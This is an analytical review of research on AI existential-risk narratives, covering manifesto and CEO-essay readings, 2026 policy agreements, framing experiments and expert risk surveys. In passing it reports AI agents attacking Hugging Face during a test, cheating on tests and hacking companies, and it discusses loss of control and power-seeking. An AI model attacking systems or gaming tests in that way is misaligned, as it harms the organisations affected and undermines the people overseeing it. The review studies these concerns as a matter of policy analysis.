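The review also counts the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen among the longtermists who spread alarm about AI, and says that their ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, and his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, lists "existential risk" among the names used by a campaign against technology. His firm also opposed the California AI safety bill that the review presents as a product of existential-risk thinking.

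Thiel's record is more mixed. He helped build the movement as an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, but in a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* he suggested that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about existential risk and the need to regulate it. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The review's case is stronger for Elon Musk, who signed the letter calling for a pause.

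The mistake matters because the reviewers suspect companies of using fear of AI to attract attention and investment. Some companies may do that, but Andreessen invests in AI and attacks the fear, so we can't predict which story people will prefer from whether they have money in AI.

### From weak papers to an implausible future

Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures they studied are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They found many papers with poor arguments, but a claim can be true even if most people who publish on it argue badly.

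The inference would be reasonable if the corpus contained the best available arguments. The reviewers initially assumed something like this, reasoning that strict indexing standards would ensure careful argument, but their own results count against it. If indexed journals publish bold, unsupported claims about AI, then indexing is a poor sign of quality, and we have no reason to expect the best case for existential risk to appear in those journals. The reviewers partly recognize this when they ask whether competition for citations rewards sensational papers.

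Thorstad's wording helps to separate the two ideas. In a November 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions behind the singularity "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", which is a judgement about the arguments. He still thinks we should give the singularity a low probability, but for that he relies on the extra premise that such extreme growth is improbable before we look at the evidence. The reviewers would need a similar premise about losing control of AI, and an argument for it. They also say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, which makes it hard to see how a survey of the literature could have settled the matter.

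Critics also use vague language. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that Joy Buolamwini, who criticizes the focus on extinction, moves between deadly weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. It also notes that Yoshua Bengio, who warns of extinction, uses "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. By the reviewers' reasoning, Buolamwini's vagueness could suggest that present harms are implausible, a conclusion they would rightly reject.

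### Responsible speculation

The reviewers don't want people to stop speculating, which they say stimulates the imagination and helps people break out of established ways of thinking. But speculation about AI takes place in public, among companies that profit from attention, and governments can only deal with so many problems at once. Responsible authors should therefore consider the effect of words such as "apocalyptic", start from well-supported premises and connect their scenarios to actual conditions. The reviewers are surprised that the struggle over chips, financial bubbles, the costs of climate change and the concentration of AI infrastructure never appear as starting points.

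This is good advice, and it follows from the finding about missing conditions whether or not a catastrophe is plausible. The reviewers seem to expect such conditions mostly to make catastrophe less likely. A shortage of chips or the end of an investment bubble could delay powerful AI. But rivalry between the United States and China could lead both to skip safety tests, and if infrastructure were concentrated, a system that escaped control would need to break into fewer places.

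The reviewers mainly recommend shifting attention from the worst possible consequences of AI to the way it is embedded in society today. They assume that attention to one takes away from the other, which needs to be tested on people. Research on existential risk can also begin with present conditions. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) considers how existing systems could affect known dangers from other sources, without assuming AGI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a sudden takeover with an accumulation of smaller harms that gradually weakens institutions until a shock causes collapse. A ministry that studied who owns data centres, how much hospitals rely on one supplier and whether anyone can switch a system off would be following the reviewers' advice while also working on the risk they advise it not to prioritize.

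## Comparative readings of company, campaign and government texts

Politicians wondering what AGI will bring are probably more likely to have read an open letter, or an essay by the head of an AI company, than any of the 81 academic papers in the Karlsruhe review. Several researchers have compared such texts. Most of these researchers use Jasanoff and Kim's concept of the sociotechnical imaginary instead of vision assessment, so they look for different things.

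### Imaginaries and visions

An imaginary is a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, institutions support, and people act out in public, for example in speeches, laws and budgets. Jasanoff and Kim first applied the concept to nations and later extended it to companies.

TA researchers use "vision" more broadly than "imaginary". Kurzweil's book contained a vision on the day it came out, even if nobody agreed with him, and a vision can also be a catastrophe that nobody wants. To show that an imaginary exists, a researcher needs evidence from outside the text that institutions have adopted it.

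Jasanoff and Grunwald also have different purposes. Jasanoff wants to explain how a society's technology and its ideas of good order shape each other. Comparing countries helps with this, because if two countries have similar reactors but regulate them differently, the reactors can't explain the difference. She can leave open whether the imagined future will arrive, but Grunwald advises a parliament, so he or a colleague must eventually say whether it should prepare for that future.

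Bareis's dissertation, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (2025), draws on both traditions and finds a problem for TA. The field assumes that the state seeks the common good, but a government may use a vision to gain an advantage over other governments.

Bareis's example is the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 the German delegation proposed that a weapon counts as autonomous only if it can learn and develop self-awareness. No weapon can develop self-awareness, so a ban with this definition would have banned nothing. According to Bareis, the delegates could not even agree whether autonomous weapons already exist. He attributes the confusion partly to ignorance and partly to strategy. An analyst who read the German proposal only for its hopes and fears about machines would miss its possible strategic use in the negotiations.

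### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three groups that disagree about the risks of AI: people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and critical scholars, who study the harm it does now. They took one text from each:

- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded;
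- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by Marc Andreessen;
- *Research Philosophy* (2022), by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google.

The readings compare company, campaign and government texts on four points: each text's picture of a good or bad future, its social order and values, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much influence it leaves to people.

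| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Humanity survives only if governments halt or strictly control superintelligence | Growth and technology end material scarcity | Technology serves marginalized communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order | Everyone loses if superintelligence goes wrong, including its makers | Builders and markets lead, while regulators and critics get in the way | Communities share decisions, authorship and pay |
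| Science and technology | Great benefits, but people may lose control of them | The source of nearly all progress | Political, because the effects depend on who builds it and for whom |
| If nobody intervenes | Catastrophe | Prosperity, as long as governments stay out of the way | More inequality |

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that the three texts contradict one another on almost everything else, but each presents the future as settled unless people accept the remedy it proposes. They call this determinism and think it leaves policymakers with too few options. They would rather have governments try out rules in small pilots, record how AI systems actually affect people, and revise the rules accordingly.

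The finding is partly built into the study. According to its methods section, the study investigates how the three groups construct AI's future as inevitable, which largely assumes that they do. It also counts conditional warnings as determinism. A doctor who says that an untreated infection will kill a patient isn't a fatalist, because she thinks treatment can work. MIRI likewise asks for an international halt because it thinks a halt would work. It does treat the result of building superintelligence without a halt as almost certain, but that is a claim about machines, which people can dispute with technical arguments.

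The criticism of DAIR has less support. DAIR's document mainly explains how the institute does research, for instance that people who take part in a study should be paid. Oldenburg and Papyshev infer from it that DAIR thinks AI must otherwise entrench inequality, but they quote no sentence in which DAIR predicts this.

The results depend on which texts were chosen. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI belongs to the existential-risk group as much as MIRI's text does, but his estimate of about 5% is hardly fatalistic. The two authors acknowledge that they offer a snapshot of three prominent narratives rather than a survey of all positions.

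Oldenburg and Papyshev also look for the same determinism in national policies. The American executive order of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which they take as a sign that officials equate more computing power with more danger. Some officials may have thought this, but they may also have needed a way to decide whom to ask for a safety report, and computing power is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do. The study contains no evidence for choosing between these explanations, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how the narratives reach policymakers.

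Their own proposal depends on the hope that AI regulators can learn from accidents, as nuclear regulators did from Three Mile Island and Fukushima. MIRI objects that the first real loss of control might also be the last. They mention this objection and reply that most AI failures so far have been gradual and observable, but decline to pursue it further. A government would need an answer to it before relying on their proposal.

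### Two essays by heads of AI companies

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age* in September. It is about a thousand words long. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October, at roughly ten times the length. Barkett argues that both men present AGI as the next stage of history and their own companies as its rightful stewards. They do it with the same four devices:

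- **Self-exemption:** the author distances himself from prophets and hype, then prophesies. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, and goes on to describe the end of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
- **Teleological naturalization:** the author makes a series of choices look like the course of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to a "path to the Intelligence Age", as if the destination had been there all along.
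- **Qualified acknowledgment:** the author admits a risk and quickly absorbs it into the good news. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then remarks that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability:** the author describes a future that needs a company like his, without promoting the company. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice. But if readers want the cures, somebody has to build the AI.

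The reading of Altman is convincing. He sums up the research behind modern AI as "deep learning worked", and Barkett notes that this leaves out the people who chose and funded one line of research over others. Altman's "we" also shifts between humanity and the company without notice. He asks for far more chips and energy, and warns that AI will otherwise become a scarce resource that people fight wars over. A reader who has accepted that the Intelligence Age is inevitable will find this request much easier to grant.

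The evidence on Amodei is weaker. Barkett's main quotation for inevitability is a passage about where humanity was already heading, but Amodei is talking there about democracy and the rule of law, not AGI. He also writes "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", which stops short of claiming inevitability.

It is hard to see what Amodei could have written to escape Barkett's diagnosis. Barkett counts any doubt he expresses as self-exemption and any omission of his company as implicit indispensability. Barkett recognizes this problem and proposes a test, that a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei seems to meet this test when he lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as slow experiments and lack of data, and uses them to argue for roughly a tenfold acceleration in biology instead of an unlimited one. Barkett replies that the list only makes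 the optimism seem calculated, but no hedge could pass the test by that standard.

Barkett argues more broadly that the companies' position produces this rhetoric, because two rivals with different cultures would otherwise have tried to sound different. Barkett concedes that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. Both texts are also visionary essays by company heads for a general audience, and the genre may also explain why they are alike. One could test this by adding an essay on gene therapy by the head of a drug company. If it contained the same four devices, they would have little to do with AGI. Barkett calls the lack of a comparable counterexample informative, but it mostly means that nobody has tested the thesis.

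Barkett wants public forums in which OpenAI and Anthropic have to argue as businesses with interests, on the same footing as everyone else, because voters have no power to remove them. Voters can remove a government if they dislike its plans for a technology. Barkett does not claim that the predictions in Altman's and Amodei's essays are wrong, or that readers believe them, and the case for these forums depends on neither claim.

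### Definitions and interests

A comparison can go wrong because the texts use "AGI" to mean different things. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a September 2025 briefing from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, describes how four groups use the term. Researchers think of flexible thinking, independent learning and the transfer of knowledge to new problems. Companies emphasize performance and wide use. Science fiction writers imagine superhuman minds with feelings and goals of their own, and much of the public expects a conscious machine that can do everything. So when a company announces that AGI is near, it may mean software that can do most office work, while many people think it means a conscious being.

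The briefing also lists what each group wants from the term: companies want investment and a market advantage, writers want drama, and researchers want a theoretical understanding of intelligence. This description leaves out that researchers also compete for grants and attention. The network's table has no data on how often each group uses each definition, so it is best read as a list of possible misunderstandings to check for.

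In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) examines about a dozen common stories about AI and asks who benefits when people believe several of them. For example, when people say that an AI system "decided" to reject a loan, they draw attention away from the bank that bought the system and chose its purpose. The story that AI will take everyone's job is useful to companies that sell AI, because it makes the product sound powerful, and to employers, because frightened workers accept lower pay. Rehak argues that managers are the ones who cut jobs, and that laws and company strategy influence whether they do.

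This improves on the usual suspicion that only optimists are acting out of self-interest. But Rehak does not measure wages or sales, so the benefits are plausible guesses. A union could use the same frightening story to win stronger protection against dismissal, and then workers would benefit instead.

### Pacing the frontier

The readings below apply four questions adapted from these studies to three sets of documents from 2026. The questions are who acts, what the authors treat as inevitable, what they ask for now, and who would gain. The readings illustrate the method and do not report published findings.

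In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces its central passage in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and puts the number of signatories at 1,224. An unofficial copy of the signatory list from 28 July, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous.

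The signatories want the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing the automation of AI research. They treat competition as fixed, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They are asking now for the ability to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

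The letter makes almost the same request that Anthropic had published in June, so it is harder to read as a revolt by worried employees against their bosses. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let companies and governments slow or pause development together. A leading company might well gain from such a mechanism, because it would keep its lead. There is also a large financial incentive against slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the stock market now depends on the story of AI's growth.

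Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and asked companies to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test in July. Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* reports that his plan begins with outside evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

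Amodei does not treat disaster as inevitable. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

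Amodei assumes that somebody will build the technology. If careful companies refused, he argues, humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would get the technology instead. This premise is worth examining closely because it justifies Anthropic's existence. Testing it would require finding out how quickly Chinese companies could catch up if American ones slowed down, and how much that depends on access to chips. The role of chips is especially relevant because Amodei wants to keep the most advanced ones out of China.

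Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that some readers took the essay for marketing, while others thought it far too weak. It also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which saw an attempt to keep China out and preserve an American monopoly. Each reading has some support in the plan. The marketing reading explains the first step less well, because a company about to sell shares has reason to avoid inviting in outsiders who can walk around and report what goes wrong. But those outsiders could also reassure investors, so this objection is not decisive.

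The essay is also a small test of Barkett's thesis, because the same author wrote it at the same company two years later. Amodei still uses some of the same devices, such as placing AI in a long line of technological miracles and mentioning that people have accused Anthropic of hype. But he now discusses Anthropic openly, and the risks he acknowledges change what he asks for. If the company's position had compelled the earlier rhetoric, more of it would probably have survived. Barkett could answer that the position has changed too, because an incident has made the danger harder to play down.

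### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

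The companies therefore act, and the president mainly brings them together. The title is much more ambitious than the contents, since auditors and board committees are ordinary tools of corporate governance that are also common in banking. Calling the document an accord on superintelligence suggests that superintelligence is coming and that these six companies will have it. The title only implies this, whereas an explicit prediction would invite people to ask for evidence.

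The companies get a way to show that they are responsible without a law that could punish them. Trump gets a role in managing a technology he has refused to slow down. According to Alberto, Trump answered Amodei's proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The public benefits if the auditors find problems and someone then has to fix them. An assessor could use consequentialist TA to study whether anyone will, starting now by comparing the accord with voluntary audits in other industries.

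An auditor also resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator, so the essay and the accord share a measure, although their authors disagree about the pace of development. Someone who believes superintelligence is coming and someone who just wants well-run companies could both support it. Comparative studies that look for opposing worldviews can easily miss such overlaps, which may be the most useful findings for a parliament.

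### One dialogue with two names

A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI. The American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). Washington also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents.

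Here only the two states act. Other countries, which would also suffer from a serious accident, have no part in the talks, and neither do the companies that would know about it first. At this stage, both sides ask for little more than further meetings and a way to warn each other.

The American name for the talks implies that governments already have to discuss superintelligence. The Chinese name covers that subject but also factory robots, chip exports and translation software. Having two names lets each government tell its own public that the talks are about the subject it wanted to discuss. Both governments gain from looking responsible. Beijing also gains recognition as Washington's equal in AI, which matters because it sees American chip controls as an attempt to hold it back.

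The autonomous weapons talks are a reason to take the difference in names seriously, because a disagreement there about what the subject was became an obstacle to any agreement on rules. If an American official one day reports a "superintelligence incident", the Chinese side will need to know what would count as one. Still, this may be reading too much into a title. Trump's officials had used "Super Intelligence" for the accord as well, so it may simply be their word for AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry may prefer plain names.

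### Choosing the texts

These three readings have the same weakness as the studies they borrow from, which is that the results depend on which documents were chosen. In September 2026 the sponsors of state laws on advanced AI published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They call recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a warning shot, and fear for the systems that keep society running. If this statement had been read instead of the accord, American government would have seemed alarmed rather than relaxed.

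The choice of passage matters just as much. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he calls humanity's coming rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In the same essay, he writes that nothing in it is meant to express "certainty or even likelihood", and that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. Depending on which quotation an analyst has, Amodei looks like either a determinist or a careful man who admits that he may be wrong.

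Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing documents according to a rule fixed in advance. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite two studies that come closer to doing so. Onur Bakiner analyzed 302 responses to the draft of the European AI Act, and Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the official AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. The second study found that all four governments describe AI as inevitable and disruptive but connect it with different national hopes. A researcher could not get this result by selecting one unusually enthusiastic minister. However, committees write official strategies cautiously, so the study provides less evidence of what individual politicians believe.

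### Reading the critics by the same rules

Critics of AGI visions have their own vision, in which powerful organizations use AI to watch, sort and underpay people, and talk of a distant superintelligence helps them avoid blame. The four questions apply to it as well. In this vision, companies and governments act, communities can resist, and AI will deepen existing inequality unless communities resist. In the present, the critics ask for regulation, a right to refuse harmful systems, and research that includes the people affected. Those people would benefit, and so would the institutes that do the research.

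The last point doesn't show that the harms are invented. Rehak's article had funding from the German research ministry, but that doesn't make his account of how predictive policing software failed any better or worse. Likewise, Amodei's share sale is a reason to check his claims about dangerous agents against the technical reports, but it isn't evidence of what those reports contain.

Some critics focus more on the motives behind AGI speculation than on its arguments. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces this speculation to "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality", charlatanism and business interests. He objects to Bostrom that software with a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but this misreads the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that such software would seek power as a means to its goal.

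Critics make predictions too. Rehak says that neither salvation by a good AI nor extinction by an uncontrollable one "is to be expected", and a few paragraphs later that the future is unwritten. He also argues, in criticizing predictive policing, that society does not follow fixed laws, so we can't predict what people will do from past data. If so, it is hard to see how he can rule out extinction, which depends partly on how people build and use these machines.

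His better argument is the technical claim that language models only recombine text statistically, have no internal picture of a situation, and so cannot manipulate anyone strategically. This claim can be tested, and it was already contested when he published it in June 2025. A hospital that loses its computers to an AI agent has the same problem whether or not the agent meant to do it. He might still say that the state legislators misuse the word "scheming" and that the companies are responsible for whatever their agents do, and he would have a point about responsibility.

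## Experiments and expert surveys

Vision assessment depends on the claim that visions affect people now. Researchers who apply it to AI often add that stories of catastrophe distract people from the harm AI already does. Comparing texts cannot show how they affect readers, but experimenters can test both claims by giving people such stories and measuring what changes.

The claim about distraction is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, one expert praised the stories in Nick Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books, but added that the greatest risk isn't necessarily the one that is easy to talk about. The best-known version is a 2023 *Nature* editorial, in which the editors told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital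 Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though its committee would not rule out a catastrophe.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and questions each one. For example, critics say that such talk increases hype and investment, but ChatGPT explains the investment more simply and would also explain why more people began to worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

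### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

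Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, the question was how capable AI is of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study included all three questions. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings, in points on the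 scale.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks the effects that stayed statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

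The first row supports the basic claim of vision assessment. Five short texts made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect is small, about 7% of the scale, and on a ten-point version of the same question it was not statistically significant after the correction.

The other rows are evidence against distraction. Most of their numbers are positive, including the only clearly significant one, whereas they should be negative if catastrophe stories reduced concern about present harms. Participants in all groups also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

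The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051). It did not recur in the third study, which had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one per category. The P value reported for the third study implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely there, but the experiments don't rule out a smaller effect.

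Participants rated the potential impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate ones, which is a reason for caution about what the ratings measure. Someone who took the question literally would have to rate human extinction far above biased software or lost jobs. Perhaps many people gave a high number to anything that sounded bad, in which case the impact scale would also be poor at detecting a change in priorities.

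Experts may also react differently from the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, Bill Joy's *Wired* essay, a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future, or a *Wired* article that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. This design suits vision assessment because researchers can measure the effect of one particular vision, whereas a case study of Joy can only show who quoted him.

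### From readers to institutions

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. Critics are often more concerned about what governments and funders do, and the results don't transfer easily to institutions. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for only ten hearings has to choose between topics. Its members could be as worried about biased software as before and still use the hearings for superintelligence.

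In the first two studies, participants also ranked outcomes, which forced them to choose and is therefore closer to the committee's situation. Participants could also sign a petition for responsible AI development. However, the published article focuses on the ratings and bases its case against distraction on them.

The experiments also don't test the effect of repetition. People who follow the news have seen warnings about AI for years, and nobody can infer the effect of that from five headlines. Repetition might slowly change what people consider important, or it might bore them. All three studies also date from before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. In early 2024, it was easier to treat loss of control over AI and present-day harm from AI as separate subjects.

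When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones, a more modest claim than the article's title makes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, likewise accepts the finding only as evidence against distraction in individuals, and treats the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

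Other recent studies bear on the question only indirectly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives, whereas lost jobs and damaged mental health feel close. If they are right, extinction stories are too weak to displace many other concerns among the public. But the researchers, some of whom come from organizations that campaign on AI, want to know which message works, and extinction stories can still interest ministers even if they don't interest voters.

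Information about officials and other elites is also indirect. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) summarizes earlier surveys in which elite respondents worried most about misinformation, inaccuracy and cybersecurity. Warnings about extinction had evidently not stopped them from thinking about these subjects, but the surveys don't show how they would have used their time without those warnings.

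A proper test would have to measure hearings, bills and grants. Comparing the years before and after the 2023 warnings would be misleading, because ChatGPT appeared shortly before them and increased interest in every kind of AI risk. Attention to present harms could therefore have risen even if the warnings held it back. It would be more informative to compare committees that heard such warnings with similar committees that did not.

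### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Expert surveys instead measure what informed people believe about AI's dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a large example that uses the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions anonymously over several rounds. In each round the experts give ratings and reasons, then see everyone else's and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons show when two people seem to disagree only because they understood a term differently.

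Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed them in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. To qualify, experts needed at least two years of relevant work, mostly on AI governance or risk, or three substantial research contributions in the area. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included professors, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies.

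The list of 24 risks ranges from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk they knew about, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for a "business as usual" scenario without additional safeguards, and again for one in which governments and organizations make "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts.

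Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Cyberattacks and weapons followed at 21%, the concentration of power at 18%, and competition between developers or states at 16.6%. With pragmatic safeguards, the average fell to 12% for both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks and weapons, and to 7% for competition, but it remained at least 5% for every risk.

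These figures are easy to misread. The $100 billion threshold is far below extinction, and a wave of AI-assisted fraud could reach it without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it, partly because existing estimates already put some damage above the original level. They warn against combining the 18 probabilities into a single probability of any catastrophe, since one event could count under several headings.

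An average can also hide disagreement among experts. If, hypothetically, a quarter of a panel said 80% and everyone else said 2%, the average would be 21.5%, although nobody believed anything close to it. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They set rules for declaring a consensus only on who is vulnerable and who is responsible. On those questions, the panel largely agreed that users and the public are most exposed, and that governments and developers of general-purpose AI should do most to address the risks.

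### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London (UCL), seems to point the other way. In June and July 2024, the researchers emailed invitations to a random selection of 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers on a large preprint site since 2020. The response rate was 7.6%, and 4,260 responses from 92 countries were usable.

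The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The UCL team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

About 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% in a survey of the British public. But the two groups mostly agreed about the harms, and both named disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top three.

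O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a correction to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. The correction is useful, but the figure depends heavily on how the team drew its categories. The team counted alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%) separately from existential risk, although the example answer for "safety" is that AGI is approaching and we are not ready. With these categories added to existential risk, the total could reach 12%, depending on how many answers appear in more than one category. The team did group malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and reports that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned at least one of them. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% gives an incomplete picture.

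The answers also give a little evidence on distraction. About half of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), but also more likely to name privacy, a present concern (5% against 2%). They were less likely to name hype. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that people's ideas about AI's future shape their concerns today, though they admit their test cannot establish a cause. People who already worried about data collection, for example, may find powerful AI easier to imagine.

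### Why the two surveys look so different

The two surveys are compatible. A newspaper would be wrong to report from the first that experts expect catastrophe, or from the second that researchers are not worried about it.

The two surveys sampled different people. The Delphi panel consists of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, who each rated only the risks in their own field. Someone who has spent years working on cyberweapons probably chose that work because she thought they were dangerous. The UCL sample includes engineers who build image recognition systems and scientists who use AI as a tool. They know how such systems work, but many have had no reason to study how one might cause a million deaths. The people who answered an unpaid survey may also differ from the more than 90% who did not. The surveys were also more than a year apart, and AI changed quickly in that time.

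The questions differ even more. A researcher can put the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 20% and still write that misinformation worries her most, because she sees it every day or thinks she can do something about it. Readers can therefore infer little from the UCL answers about how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, or from the Delphi probabilities about what worries the panel.

Saeri and colleagues also asked a question closer to UCL's, in which each expert chose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns. Cyberattacks and weapons led with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Choosing three at random would have given each risk 12.5%. In both surveys, worries are widely spread, deliberate misuse by people comes first, and false information is near the top. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the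 top concerns but only twentieth in the panel's severity ratings.

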